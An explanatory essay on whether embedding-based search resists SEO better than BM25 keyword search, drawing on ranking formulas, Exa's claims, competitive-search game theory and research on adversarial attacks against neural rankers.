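# Is embedding-based search harder to game with SEO than keyword search?

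## How keyword search and embedding search score a page

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a web page, or the links to it, so that the page ranks higher in search results. It ranges from clear headings and plain writing to deceptive spam. According to *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010), the incentive exists because people scan and click only the top few results, so a page's position largely determines how many visitors it gets.

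For most of the web's history, search engines matched the words of a query against the words of a page. Many newer engines, including some that supply AI assistants, compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some companies that build these engines, including Exa, say that embedding search resists SEO and that keyword search is easy to manipulate. Critics reply that people who write pages adapt to any ranking method. Both positions depend on how an engine scores a page.

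### BM25, the standard keyword formula

Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed BM25 at City University in London, and it became the standard formula for keyword ranking. It adds up one contribution for every query word t that occurs on the page:

score = sum over t of IDF(t) × [ tf × (k1 + 1) ] / [ tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl) ]

Here tf is the number of times the page uses the word, dl is the page's length in words, and avdl is the average page length in the collection. The engine's operator chooses k1 and b.

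IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives rarer words more weight. A common version is ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a word that appears on 100 pages has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that appears on 100,000 has a weight of about 2.2. An author has almost no influence over this weight because it depends on what everyone else has written.

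The tf part grows with each repetition of the query word, but by less each time. If k1 = 1.2 and the author keeps the page at exactly average length by replacing other words with the query word, the bracket with b equals 1 and the multiplier on the rarity weight is tf × 2.2 / (tf + 1.2). One use gives 2.2 / 2.2 = 1.00, three uses give 6.6 / 4.2 = 1.57, and ten give 22 / 11.2 = 1.96.

| Uses of the word | BM25 multiplier | Multiplier under a plain count |
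|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 100 |

The multiplier never reaches 2.2, however often the author repeats the word. This is because each occurrence is evidence that the page is about the thing the word names, and once that evidence is strong, another occurrence adds very little. If k1 were 0, only the word's presence would matter, and a very large k1 would make the multiplier close to the plain count. The textbook page *Okapi BM25* recommends setting k1 between 1.2 and 2.

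The parameter b controls the length correction, which lowers the scores of long pages because they contain more of any word by chance. The correction is off at b = 0 and applies in full at b = 1. At the common setting of 0.75, ten uses of a word on a page twice the average length score 1.82 instead of 1.96, while a single use on a page half the average length scores 1.26.

Some consequences for SEO follow from the arithmetic alone. Repeating a word is a poor investment after the first few uses. If a query has three words of equal rarity, a page that uses each of them once scores 3.00 rarity weights, and a page that hammers one of them can never get past 2.2. Nor can repetition of a common word make up for a missing rare one: in the million-page collection above, the common word tops out at about 4.8 and a single use of the rare word is worth 9.2. The author's best move is to cover all the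 query's words, a few times each, on a page that isn't too long. (A good page on the subject will often do this anyway.)

BM25 is therefore harder to game than the older scoring that gave keyword search its bad reputation. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005) described search engines that used variants of TF-IDF, an older formula that multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity. In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and occurs in 4 of 40 documents, so it scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. A spammer who doubles the word's share of the page doubles that score, which can keep rising until the page contains no other words.

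BM25 has no term for whether the page answers the query. If someone searches for "ibuprofen side effects", the length correction raises the score of a page that consists of only those three words. With b = 0.75 each word scores about 1.69 times its rarity weight, for a total of about 5.1 rarity weights if the words are equally rare. A genuine article of average length that uses each word three times scores 4.7. BM25 therefore ranks the three-word page higher, though spam filters would presumably catch so crude a page.

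BM25 can also miss relevant pages, because it gives a score of zero to any page that shares no words with the query. *CeQe* (Kahirov, Deshpande and Sundararaman, 2026) gives the example of a searcher who types "side effects" when the relevant document says "adverse reactions". Writers who want their pages found have to guess which words searchers will use, and much legitimate SEO consists of this guessing.

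### Dense retrieval: ranking by embeddings

A dense retriever ranks texts by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential early design, meant to match queries with relevant texts that use different words. Its example is a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain". A keyword system has little to match on there, but a good embedding places the two texts near each other.

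Karpukhin and colleagues cut English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network (a copy of BERT, a language model from Google) turned each passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which the system stored. When a question arrives, a second copy of BERT, trained separately, turns it into a vector of the same size, and the system looks up the nearest stored vectors. Embedding passages and questions separately makes the method practical, because the system does the heavy computation on the passages only once, in advance.

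Under BM25, someone trying to game the system can make a page match more queries by adding words one at a time. A dense retriever gives each text a single vector, computed before any query arrives, so the author has to make that one vector work for every query they are targeting. This constraint is weaker in practice because engines commonly embed a long page in pieces, and an author can always write more pages.

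The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions. If the system first scales all vectors to length 1, the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

This invented example uses two numbers per text to illustrate the ranking. The first measures how much a text concerns painkillers, and the second how much it concerns medical risk. The query "ibuprofen side effects" gets (0.8, 0.6). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which seldom have such clear meanings.

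- An article on adverse reactions to anti-inflammatory drugs gets (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with the query is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
- A shop page that sells ibuprofen gets (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.80.
- A page on the risks of mountaineering gets (−0.6, 0.8) and a cosine of 0.

The article ranks higher, although it may contain none of the query's words. Suppose the shop's owner then adds a few paragraphs on stomach upsets and dosage, and the page's vector moves to (0.9, 0.44). Its cosine rises to 0.98, which puts it above the article. Adding the paragraphs is gaming if they are filler and an improvement if they are accurate and useful, but the cosine is the same in both cases.

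A page gets the highest possible cosine, 1, when its vector points in the same direction as the query's. If a system encodes queries and pages with the same network and in the same way, a page containing only the query's text gets that score, so the three-word page that did so well under BM25 would get a perfect score here too. Karpukhin and colleagues use separate networks for questions and passages, so such a page is not guaranteed a perfect score, and its score depends on what the passage network learned in training. Query injection, which means inserting a query's text into a page that does not answer it, tries to exploit the closeness between a query and its own text, and researchers have measured how well it works on real models.

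Training is where a dense retriever gets its notion of relevance. The developers collect pairs of a query and a passage that answers it, add passages that do not answer it (called negatives), and adjust the network to reduce this quantity for each query:

loss = −ln( e^(s⁺/τ) / [ e^(s⁺/τ) + sum over negatives of e^(s⁻/τ) ] )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the query and the right passage, each s⁻ is the similarity between the query and a wrong one, and τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences count. The fraction is the right passage's share of the total. If the right passage has a cosine of 0.80, a single wrong one has 0.78, and τ is 0.02, the right passage's share is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and the training step widens the gap between the two scores. Over many such steps, query embeddings move closer to those of the passages that answer them and away from the rest.

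The choice of negatives matters a great deal. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 128 questions at a time and used the answers to the other 127 as negatives for each. They added one passage per question that BM25 had ranked high but that did not contain the answer. Random negatives are too easy, because a network can tell a question about Sauron from a passage on tax law without learning much. In *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) report results on MS MARCO, a standard test collection of web queries, using a score that rises as the first correct passage gets closer to the top of the results. The score was 0.261 with negatives from the same batch, 0.299 with negatives picked by BM25, and 0.330 with negatives that stayed hard for the retriever itself. They also warn that negatives picked by BM25 can bias a model towards word overlap.

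Embedding models are trained at a larger scale than they were in 2020. *UIBK-Embedding* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) describes a model pre-trained on 331 million pairs of texts and then refined on 1.56 million queries with 14 hard negatives each. The model also keeps a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so each query token can be matched to the most similar token in the document. This technique, called late interaction, does better than a single vector when one name or phrase determines whether a document is relevant, and worse when a long query has to match as a whole.

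Two features of the training are relevant to manipulation. First, the negatives that Karpukhin and colleagues used were ordinary Wikipedia passages that resembled the answer. Nobody had written them to fool a ranker, so the network was not trained to resist texts of that kind. Second, for three of the five question sets, the positive was the passage that BM25 ranked highest among those containing the answer, so a dense retriever trained this way has partly learned from BM25 what counts as relevant.

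It still did much better than BM25 on most of the tests. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25. The exception was SQuAD, where BM25 led by 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and so reused its words. These figures don't measure resistance to SEO, because the passages came from an encyclopaedia whose writers were not competing for rank.

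### What happens after the first score

Few search engines rank by BM25 or cosine similarity alone. A typical engine works in stages, and "keyword" or "embedding" usually refers only to the first stage, retrieval, which uses a score that is quick to compute to cut millions or billions of pages down to a list of candidates.

Many systems now run both kinds of retrieval and merge the lists. According to Kahirov and colleagues, this hybrid retrieval has become the default where search feeds a language model. On their seven test collections, a merged list found on average about 4% more of the relevant documents in its top 100 than embeddings alone and about 10% more than BM25 alone. A popular way to merge is reciprocal rank fusion, which scores a page by adding 1 / (k + rank) for each list it appears in. With the usual k of 60, a page that comes first in one list and is missing from the other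 gets 0.016 points, and a page that comes tenth in both gets 0.029. Manipulating only one of the two scores therefore helps a page less than it would in an engine that uses that score alone.

A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together, then reorders the list. The list has to be short because the reranker is slow. Kahirov and colleagues timed hybrid retrieval at 29 to 58 milliseconds per query, but when they ran a small reranker over every candidate, a query took between 25 and 86 seconds. A reranker also cannot bring back a page that retrieval missed, so an author's page must first get through retrieval, and its final position then depends on other models.

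Neural rerankers can score text much as keyword search does. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, examined how a small, widely used reranker computes its scores. They gave it pairs of nearly identical texts, such as a sentence about Quebec with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end, and traced which internal components produced the difference in score. Some components counted query words and near-synonyms, giving less weight to each further repetition and taking document length into account. Another stored something close to each word's rarity. A simple formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the reranker's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. The study covers one model, and the formula misses part of what it does, but extra keywords can evidently raise a neural reranker's score too.

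Search engines also use other signals around these stages, many of them unrelated to the query. Doug Turnbull, a search consultant, lists trustworthiness, popularity and recency as things that similarity between query and passage doesn't measure. Google's guide to its ranking systems lists several that match concepts rather than exact words, as well as PageRank, which judges pages by the links that point to them, and systems that favour fresh results, limit most sites to two listings and detect spam. A trade-press report, *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, quotes Nayak, a Google search executive, on how Google first cuts the field to tens of thousands of pages, then to several hundred, before a phase that uses machine learning.

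So a test of BM25 against a dense retriever compares two components of a search engine. A live engine may use either or both, and most of its resistance to SEO manipulation may still come from other parts.

### Tactics on text and tactics on links

Search engines have traditionally combined relevance, which they judge from the text of the page and the query, with importance or authority, which they judge largely from links. The term "SEO" covers different tactics for each.

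Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina catalogued the spam techniques that act on text. Spammers repeated a few target words, or dumped whole dictionaries onto a page to match obscure queries. They also inserted keywords into copied news articles and combined sentences from different sources. They put these words in the page's body, title, hidden description tags and web address.

Link tactics manipulate which pages link to the target. A spammer can build a "farm" of pages that all link to one target, post links in blog comments and open directories, trade links with others, or buy an expired domain to inherit the links that still lead to it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina model a spammer with a limited budget, who pays to maintain each of their own pages and can plant links on only a limited number of other people's pages. Spammers can also combine links with keywords by putting keywords in a link's clickable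 text, which search engines often treat as a description of the page it leads to.

According to Castillo and Davison's survey, spammers first manipulated page text and web addresses, then took up deceptive linking once engines began to count links, and later imitated ordinary users when engines began to learn from clicks. One team cited in the survey ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their place to link manipulation.

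Google's current spam policies still cover text-based tactics such as keyword stuffing, hidden text and mass-produced low-value pages. They also cover tactics based on links or reputation, such as buying links, using expired domains and publishing third-party articles on a well-known site to benefit from its reputation. The policies now include attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google's results.

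Replacing BM25 with embeddings changes only how a search engine scores text. Link farms inflate PageRank, not BM25 scores, so an engine that combines PageRank with embeddings is still vulnerable to them. An engine that ranks by content alone avoids link spam, but it also loses the evidence that links provide, which removes one obstacle to ranking a new spam page.

### What "harder to game" can mean

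People who argue over whether one kind of search is harder to game than another are often thinking of different quantities, three of which are worth distinguishing.

**The resources needed for a given rise in rank.** These are the money, labour or computing an author needs to move a page from, say, position 30 to position 3. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, an overview of the field, puts the cost of creating additional content for a search engine at nothing or next to nothing, which is why some defences rely on scarcer things, such as domain registrations and internet addresses. Cost matters because most spam is a business. Castillo and Davison cite an estimate for 2005 that spammers earned a few dollars' commission per sale on Amazon or eBay and about six dollars per sale of Viagra, and needed millions of page views to stay profitable. At margins like those, even a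 modest rise in cost can put a spammer out of business.

SEO tactics differ in how many authors can use them. Any shop owner can repeat a phrase, but computing a string of text that pulls a page's embedding towards a chosen query takes programming skill, and often a copy of the model or one like it. Such a tactic may cost very little per page for those who can use it and still be unavailable to everyone else. The number of people who can use it can change quickly, since anyone may publish a tool and many embedding models are free to download. That number also affects what the tactic is worth, because a top ten has only ten places and a tactic gives no advantage if every competitor uses it.

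**Manipulation can be judged by how much worse it makes the results for the searcher.** An author who raises a page's rank by improving the page harms only competitors. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina count an action as spam when it boosts a page's rank without improving the page's true value. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* similarly describes spam as imitating the signals of quality without delivering the quality. When Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina searched a major engine for "Kaiser pharmacy", the second result was a site that repeated a few lines of dictionary definitions over thousands of pages. Researchers usually measure this harm by comparing the quality of the top ten results before and after the manipulation, using either new judgments from people or existing ones.

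An engine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Castillo and Davison illustrate the difference between spam and low quality with bmw.de, which Google temporarily removed from its index in 2006. BMW's site had broken the rules, but it was still the right page for someone who searched for the company's name. Conversely, an engine that only a few specialists know how to manipulate can still seriously harm a searcher if one of them puts a false answer at the top of the results.

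## The case that embedding search resists SEO

Exa, which sells web search to companies that build AI agents and chatbots, claimed in its *FAQs* as of October 2025 that its results were "not influenced by SEO", unlike those of Google and other engines. The company supported this with an example but no measurements. It said a Google search for "companies working on AI for finance" typically returns articles with titles like "Top 10 companies developing AI for financial services", whereas Exa returns the companies' own sites.

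That sentence about SEO no longer appears in Exa's FAQ as of 5 December 2026. Exa now says only that its engine "can search by meaning" and was built for software rather than for "ad-driven browsing". Exa rewrote the whole page, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean it changed its mind. In its marketing page *Which search API automatically filters out SEO spam and content farms* (December 2025), Exa still promised that Websets, its list-building product, discards SEO spam automatically. It gave no figures and also advised customers to block known content farms (sites that mass-produce cheap articles to attract search traffic) by domain.

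Jason Liu, who hosted a session with Exa's chief executive, Will Bryk, made a weaker claim in September 2025. Liu's write-up, *Why Google Search Sucks for AI (Will Bryk, Exa)* on jxnl.co, ends with questions and answers in Liu's words, not Bryk's. In one answer, Liu writes that embeddings make Exa "inherently more resistant to traditional SEO manipulation techniques" that work on keyword algorithms. He claims only that Exa resists the old tactics better, so he could be right even if people find new tactics that work on embeddings.

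Exa and its supporters give four reasons for this resistance, and only one of them is wholly about embeddings.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

In the interview *Will Bryk, CEO of Exa, on building search for AI agents* (Asplund, 2024), Bryk compared keyword and embedding search using the query "startups working on futuristic hardware". A keyword engine looks for pages that contain "startup", "futuristic" and "hardware", and often finds articles about startups. An embedding engine compares the meaning of the query with that of each page, so it can return the startups themselves.

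If an engine compares meanings, repeating a word should help a page little. Under BM25, by contrast, using "ibuprofen" ten times instead of once nearly doubles what the word adds to the page's score. In the previous section's invented two-number example, the shop page that sells ibuprofen had the vector (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.80 with "ibuprofen side effects". Ten more mentions of the drug would not make the page any more about medical risk, so its vector and cosine would stay the same. To raise the cosine, the owner would have to write about side effects.

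Embeddings should also weaken the old trick of filling a page with a dictionary's worth of words to match obscure queries. Suppose such a page is twenty times the average length and uses each word once. With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, BM25 still gives each word 0.11 of its rarity weight, which is enough to rank the page first for a one-word query that no other page matches. A dense retriever represents the whole page as a single vector, which is unlikely to be the closest match for any one query because the page mixes so many topics. An engine that embeds long pages in pieces loses some of this protection, because a spammer can write each piece to match a different query.

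BM25 already gives less weight to each additional repetition of a word, so embeddings improve on it much less than on the word-counting formulas of early search engines.

Real embeddings are also messier than the toy example. Bryk (2025), in *How we're building the next generation of search*, writes that an embedding holds every argument in a document, every style choice, "even all the keywords". He sees this richness as an advantage over a keyword index. But if an embedding records a page's keywords and style, an author can change the embedding by changing either one. Experiments on real models are needed to show how much this helps with SEO.

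### Learning from the links that people share

Exa trained its original model on links. In *Beating Google at Search with Neural PageRank and $5M of H200s*, an episode of the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, Bryk said the company found links on the web, took the text around each one, hid the link and had the model predict which document it led to. If someone wrote "check out this really cool aerospace startup" and linked to SpaceX, the model had to pick SpaceX's page. After billions of such examples, the model can serve as a search engine, with the query taking the place of the text before the link.

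Early Exa users had to phrase queries the way people introduce a link. In an older FAQ, *Frequently asked questions*, Exa called "best restaurants in SF" a bad query and "Here is the best restaurant in SF:" a good one.

Bryk calls the method a "neural PageRank". If many people share the same Paul Graham essay about fundraising, the model becomes more likely to predict it, so the embeddings reflect a judgement of quality as well as relevance. He considers the method strictly more powerful than PageRank because the model also learns the many ways people describe the essay.

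Whether embeddings trained on links reflect a page's popularity depends on the negatives, the wrong answers used in training. Suppose 60% of the links that follow a phrase like "a good essay on fundraising" lead to a famous essay and 10% to an obscure one. If the developers draw negatives evenly from the whole collection, training pushes each essay's score towards the logarithm of its percentage, so the famous essay scores higher. Karpukhin and colleagues instead used the answers to other questions in the same batch as negatives. With that method, a page with many links also appears often as a wrong answer, and training pushes its score towards the logarithm of the percentage divided by the page's share of all links. If the famous essay receives one link in 10,000 and the obscure one receives one in a million, the ratios are 6,000 and 100,000, so the obscure essay scores higher. Developers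 can correct for this, but training on links doesn't by itself make a model favour popular pages.

The comparison with PageRank has another limit. PageRank counts the links to a particular page, but a neural network embedding a page that wasn't in its training data uses only the page's content. The embedding can therefore reflect, at most, whether the page resembles pages that people link to. A spammer could presumably imitate a much-shared essay and benefit from the resemblance. Bought links could also end up in the training data.

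Bryk responds to the problem of bad data by saying that Exa controls what it trains on and can favour good sources. He also says the company has since moved beyond the link-trained base model and added synthetic data and supervised training.

Only some embedding models could have this kind of protection. Karpukhin and colleagues trained their model on questions and answers, so it learned nothing about what people choose to link to. Keyword engines can also use links.

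### Choosing which pages to index

A page that isn't in the index can't rank. Bryk told Asplund in 2024 that Exa crawled "the highest quality subset" of the web that it could, and that most of what people care about fits into a few billion pages. He said there were perhaps 50 million companies, one to two billion people and 200 million research papers. Exa used to describe the result in its documentation as a "high quality, curated index".

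When Asplund asked how Exa judges quality, Bryk answered that pages people share are usually good, and that Exa prefers a trained quality model to hand-labelling, which would miss important factors. An engine can apply such a model to each set of results or to the whole collection in advance, and Bryk thought the second was probably much better. He didn't consider avoiding bad content "such a hard problem". Six months later, in his post on next-generation search, he wrote that most of the documents Exa crawls are low quality and that identifying the best addresses is "a difficult challenge".

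The index has grown a great deal since then. Exa puts it at 100 billion pages as of October 2026, chosen from more than two trillion addresses it tracks. Exa no longer uses the word "curated" to describe the index, which now includes the "broader public web". One of the listed categories is "Blog posts and listicles", the kind of page Exa once criticized Google for. Some listicles are useful, but an engine with 100 billion pages has to rely more on its ranking to resist spam.

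Slight evidence suggests that content farms are among those pages. Exa warns in its current developer guide, *Search Best Practices*, that a query with a phrase such as "avoid content farms" retrieves the kind of page it says to avoid. Bryk told Latent Space that he started the company partly because Google answered "shirts without stripes" with striped shirts.

Curation has no necessary connection with embeddings. An engine that ran BM25 over the same selected pages would keep out the same spam.

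### Charging for searches instead of selling advertising

Exa has no ads and sells its search as an API, according to *10^18 > 10^100*, Bryk's open letter to New York subway riders. Customers pay per request, and since March 2026 the standard price has been $7 per thousand searches, including page contents. Bryk told Liu's audience that this gives Exa "pristine incentives", because the company earns more when people like the results and search again, while Google earns when they click on ads. Liu's write-up lists this incentive as a second reason to expect Exa to filter out pages written for SEO.

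The argument explains why Exa would want to remove spam, but it doesn't show that Exa can. It also assumes that customers choose a search provider mainly for the quality of its results. In *Product manager at Ecosia on building AI-powered summaries with search*, Asplund interviewed a large customer. Ecosia, a search engine, pays Exa about $300,000 a month for the results behind about 500,000 AI summaries a day. Service and flexibility had mattered more to Ecosia than result quality, because search was becoming a commodity. A company could also charge per query for keyword search, so the argument isn't specific to embeddings.

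### How much of Exa is embedding search

Exa began with embeddings alone. Bryk told Latent Space that the company was "neural all the way" at the start and never thought of using keywords. It later added a keyword option. In an early version of its documentation, Exa told customers who wanted traditional search that it would "wrap traditional search providers" for them, which means passing on results from the kind of engine it criticised. When Asplund asked about the keyword option in 2024, Bryk said that embeddings do better on some queries and worse on others, and gave "William Bryk LinkedIn" as a query that works well with keywords.

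In December 2024 Exa changed its default so that each query would go to neural or keyword search, whichever suited it, according to its *Auto search as default*. By 2025 Exa was describing a default that gathers results from several methods and orders them with a reranker. So while the FAQ with the words "not influenced by SEO" was online, a customer who changed no settings could get results that keyword search had found. The same FAQ mentioned the keyword search.

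*Composing a Search Engine* (Prakash and Sridhar, 2026) gives an example of such a pipeline. It takes 50 results from the embedding index and 30 from an inverted (keyword) index, then merges them by reciprocal rank fusion with k = 60. A diagram of the wider system includes a step that limits repeated results from one domain and a reranker that weighs authority as well as relevance. Keyword search is no longer a separate option among the search types that Exa has recommended since October 2026 (Exa, *Changelog*, 2026).

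Bryk similarly qualifies his description of Google. He told Asplund that it is "fundamentally a keyword-based algorithm", but also that no outsider knows exactly how it works, that it considers quality and recency, and that it may rerank its top results with a more complicated method, possibly a language model. Google says its ranking includes matching by concept. Exa and Google therefore both use a mixture of methods, and a better result from either would be weak evidence about embeddings on their own.

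Exa also has a commercial interest in the contrast. Bryk's *Exa is Building the Search Engine for the AI Era* describes traditional search as burdened with "an SEO ecosystem to win position in the ranking". The venture capital firm a16z published the post on the day Exa announced a $225 million funding round, led by a16z, at a valuation of $2.2 billion.

No known independent test has measured Exa's resistance to SEO. Hugging Face's *Exa (type=instant)* lists the engine's results on a benchmark of news questions, but that benchmark measures whether a search leads to the right answer. To test the SEO claim, researchers would have to plant manipulated pages or track real pages as their owners optimise them. To find out whether embeddings are responsible for any resistance, they would also have to keep the index and filters fixed and change only the scoring.

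### Bryk's forecast about publishers

Asplund asked Bryk how publishers should think about AI search. Bryk said that they will optimise for being found, and that if engines find pages by meaning, publishers will try to "optimize the meaning of their content". Taken literally, this contradicts the FAQ, because if publishers can improve their results by optimising, SEO influences those results. The two statements are consistent only if the FAQ uses "SEO" to mean deceptive optimisation.

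Bryk thinks the new kind of optimising is healthier. In his view Google's keyword ranking led people to write worse and more sensational articles, whereas a publisher who optimises for meaning is at least trying to write about what people are searching for. The cheapest way to rank would then be to answer the question. The argument needs several premises:

1. Publishers write for whatever ranks them. Bryk and his critics agree on this, and the next section follows it to a different conclusion.
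2. Words that leave a page's meaning unchanged don't raise its rank. Researchers have tested this by adding repeated keywords and whole queries to texts.
3. A text can come close to a query's embedding only by addressing what the searcher asked. This fails if an attacker can compute a string that lands near the query without addressing it, which is the subject of the section on machine-optimised text.
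4. A page that addresses a question answers it. This is sometimes false, and no experiment is needed to see it. A page that gets every side effect of ibuprofen wrong is still about the side effects of ibuprofen.
5. Answering costs a publisher less than imitating an answer. Language models have made this much less safe to assume, because they write fluent paragraphs on any topic for almost nothing, and checking the facts still takes work. Experiments in which authors compete for rank bear on it.
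6. Closeness in meaning largely decides the order of results in the engines people use. The sections on combined retrieval and on live search engines test this.

Bryk gave Asplund another argument for the same conclusion, one that doesn't rely on some of these premises. He said that if the dominant engine ranks pages only by quality, publishers will produce quality, because nobody will find poor work. He also suggested that an engine paid per query could share its revenue with the publishers whose pages it uses. This argument depends on Exa's ability to recognise quality, so the filters and the training data matter more to it than the embeddings do.

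Bryk claims only that optimising meaning is healthier than optimising keywords, so the claim can hold even if some of the argument's premises are false. A shop owner who adds accurate paragraphs on the side effects of ibuprofen helps the reader, even if the only motive is a higher ranking, while repeating "ibuprofen" thirty times does not.

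## The case that authors adapt to any ranker

Bryk expects publishers to optimise the meaning of their pages once search engines rank by meaning, and he expects this to improve the web. Critics agree that publishers will adapt but doubt the results will be good. They can draw on two bodies of research, neither of which was a reply to Exa. Competitive search studies how authors respond to rankings from any kind of ranker. Adversarial machine learning studies how people can fool models that learn from data, which include embedding models but not BM25.

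### Rankings as incentives

Much of the theory of competitive search comes from Oren Kurland and Moshe Tennenholtz at the Technion and their co-authors. In *Competitive Search* (2022), Kurland and Tennenholtz point out that researchers usually test a ranking method on a fixed collection of documents. On the web, the ranking changes the collection, because authors who dislike their position rewrite their pages. They consider only legitimate edits, not spam, and hold that existing relevance scores, whether from BM25 or a neural network, don't withstand deliberate editing. For neural rankers, they partly inferred this from other fields, since they knew of very little work that had tested such rankers under attack.

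Authors usually can't see the ranking function, but they can see which page won. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) explains why it makes sense for them to move towards the winner. Suppose pages differ only in how much they say about side effects, on a scale from 0 to 1, and authors assume that the score rises to a single peak somewhere on this scale and then falls. Three authors publish pages at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the page at 0.5 wins. The author at 0.2 can conclude that the peak lies above 0.2, since otherwise the page at 0.2 would have beaten the one at 0.5. By the same reasoning, the author at 0.9 knows that the peak lies below 0.9. If editing takes a little effort, each losing author does best to take a small step towards the winner, to the nearest point that could still be the peak, and to do the same in the next round.

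The proof doesn't mention keywords or embeddings. Raifer and colleagues concede that the best ranking functions don't have a single peak, but authors with no other information may act as if they did. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) cites studies that found such copying among human authors and among language models that edit pages. In most of this theory, authors compete for one query at a time, as Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024) note in *Competitive Retrieval*, whereas a real page has to rank for many.

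Copying the top-ranked page should work well against a dense retriever. If the copy's embedding has a cosine of 0.98 with the original's, and the original has a cosine of 0.90 with the query, then the copy's cosine with the query is at least 0.79. The copier doesn't need to know anything about the model. The copier can also reword the page, which barely changes a good embedding and makes the copy harder to detect as a duplicate. Under BM25, the reworded copy has to keep the query's words.

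### When ranking by relevance stops being best

In 1977, Stephen Robertson, one of BM25's developers, set out the probability ranking principle, which is that a search engine serves its users best by listing documents in order of their probability of being relevant. His argument assumes that each document's relevance is independent of the others' and that all users value results in the same way. BM25 and cosine similarity are both ways of estimating relevance for this kind of ranking.

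Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2015), in *The probability ranking principle is not optimal in adversarial retrieval settings*, proved that the principle can fail when authors respond to rankings, even if both conditions hold. The 2017 journal version, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, contains an example with two authors and two topics. In a concrete version, suppose that two thirds of queries are about the dosage of ibuprofen and one third are about its side effects. Searchers read only the top result. An author whose page comes first earns whatever the page is worth to the searcher, which is 1 for a page devoted to the right topic. The engine breaks ties at random.

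If both authors write about dosage, each ranks first for half of the dosage queries, or a third of all queries. An author who switched to side effects would rank first for all of those queries, also a third of the total, so neither has a reason to switch. The third of searchers who ask about side effects then find nothing, although the two authors could have covered both topics. If dosage accounted for 70% of queries, an author would rank first for 35% of queries by staying and only 30% by switching, so both would certainly write about dosage.

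Ben Basat and colleagues show that no ranking function can guarantee a better outcome than ranking by relevance if every page covers a single topic and the authors write equally well. Another function can guarantee a better one if a page can cover both topics. Suppose such a page is worth 0.9 to a searcher on either topic. Ranking by relevance puts a dedicated dosage page above the two-topic page for every dosage query. The alternative puts the two-topic page first for a random 29% of dosage queries. The table gives what the second author earns if the first writes only about dosage.

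| Second author's page | Always rank by relevance | Sometimes promote the two-topic page |
|---|---|---|
| Dosage only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both topics | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Side effects only | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under the second rule, the author does best by covering both topics, and the average value to searchers rises from 0.67 to 0.95. The game has another stable outcome, in which both authors choose their page at random, with a value of 0.91. Some dosage searchers get a slightly worse page than the engine could have given them, but the side-effects searchers get an answer.

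The engine in this game has the exact relevance of each page, so the failure doesn't come from bad estimates, and replacing BM25 with perfect embeddings wouldn't fix it. But the result doesn't favor BM25 either, and the model is very simple. If the two-topic page is at most a third as useful as a dedicated page, no ranking function improves the worst case.

Ben Basat and colleagues describe an everyday version, in which an author deletes a page's unique sections so that the rest ranks better for popular queries. Keyword and embedding scoring both reward this. If a page of average length uses a query word three times and spends half its text on another subject, deleting that half raises the word's BM25 multiplier from 1.57 to 1.76, because BM25 corrects for length. If an embedding model places the two subjects at right angles and the page's vector halfway between them, the same cut raises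 its cosine similarity to the remaining subject from 0.71 to 1. Embedding each page in pieces removes much of this incentive.

### Inputs that score high without the right meaning

The adversarial argument is that some strings will have vectors close to a query's without answering the query, and an attacker can look for them. A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens can receive about 10^134 different 30-token texts. Developers train an embedding model on some hundreds of millions of texts, nearly all written by people for people to read. The model also assigns a vector to every other string, including nonsense, and nothing in the training checks whether those vectors are sensible.

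In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model. They compute how the score would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each token, swap in the token that should raise the score most, and repeat. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy but can try many variants of a page and keep those that rise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, warn that a change too small for a reader to notice might raise or lower a page's rank. They based the warning on image classifiers and other neural networks, because the vulnerability of neural rankers was then largely unexplored. Researchers have since planted machine-optimised texts in searchable collections, an attack known as corpus poisoning.

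BM25 has no hidden inputs of this kind. Anyone can work out from the formula that the best-scoring page contains little besides the query's words, so an attacker doesn't need a search algorithm to find it, and a person who looks at a high-scoring page can see why it scored well. The drawback is that any shop owner can write such a page. Embeddings may thus replace keyword stuffing, which everyone can do and filters can easily spot, with a trick that fewer people can use but that may be harder to detect.

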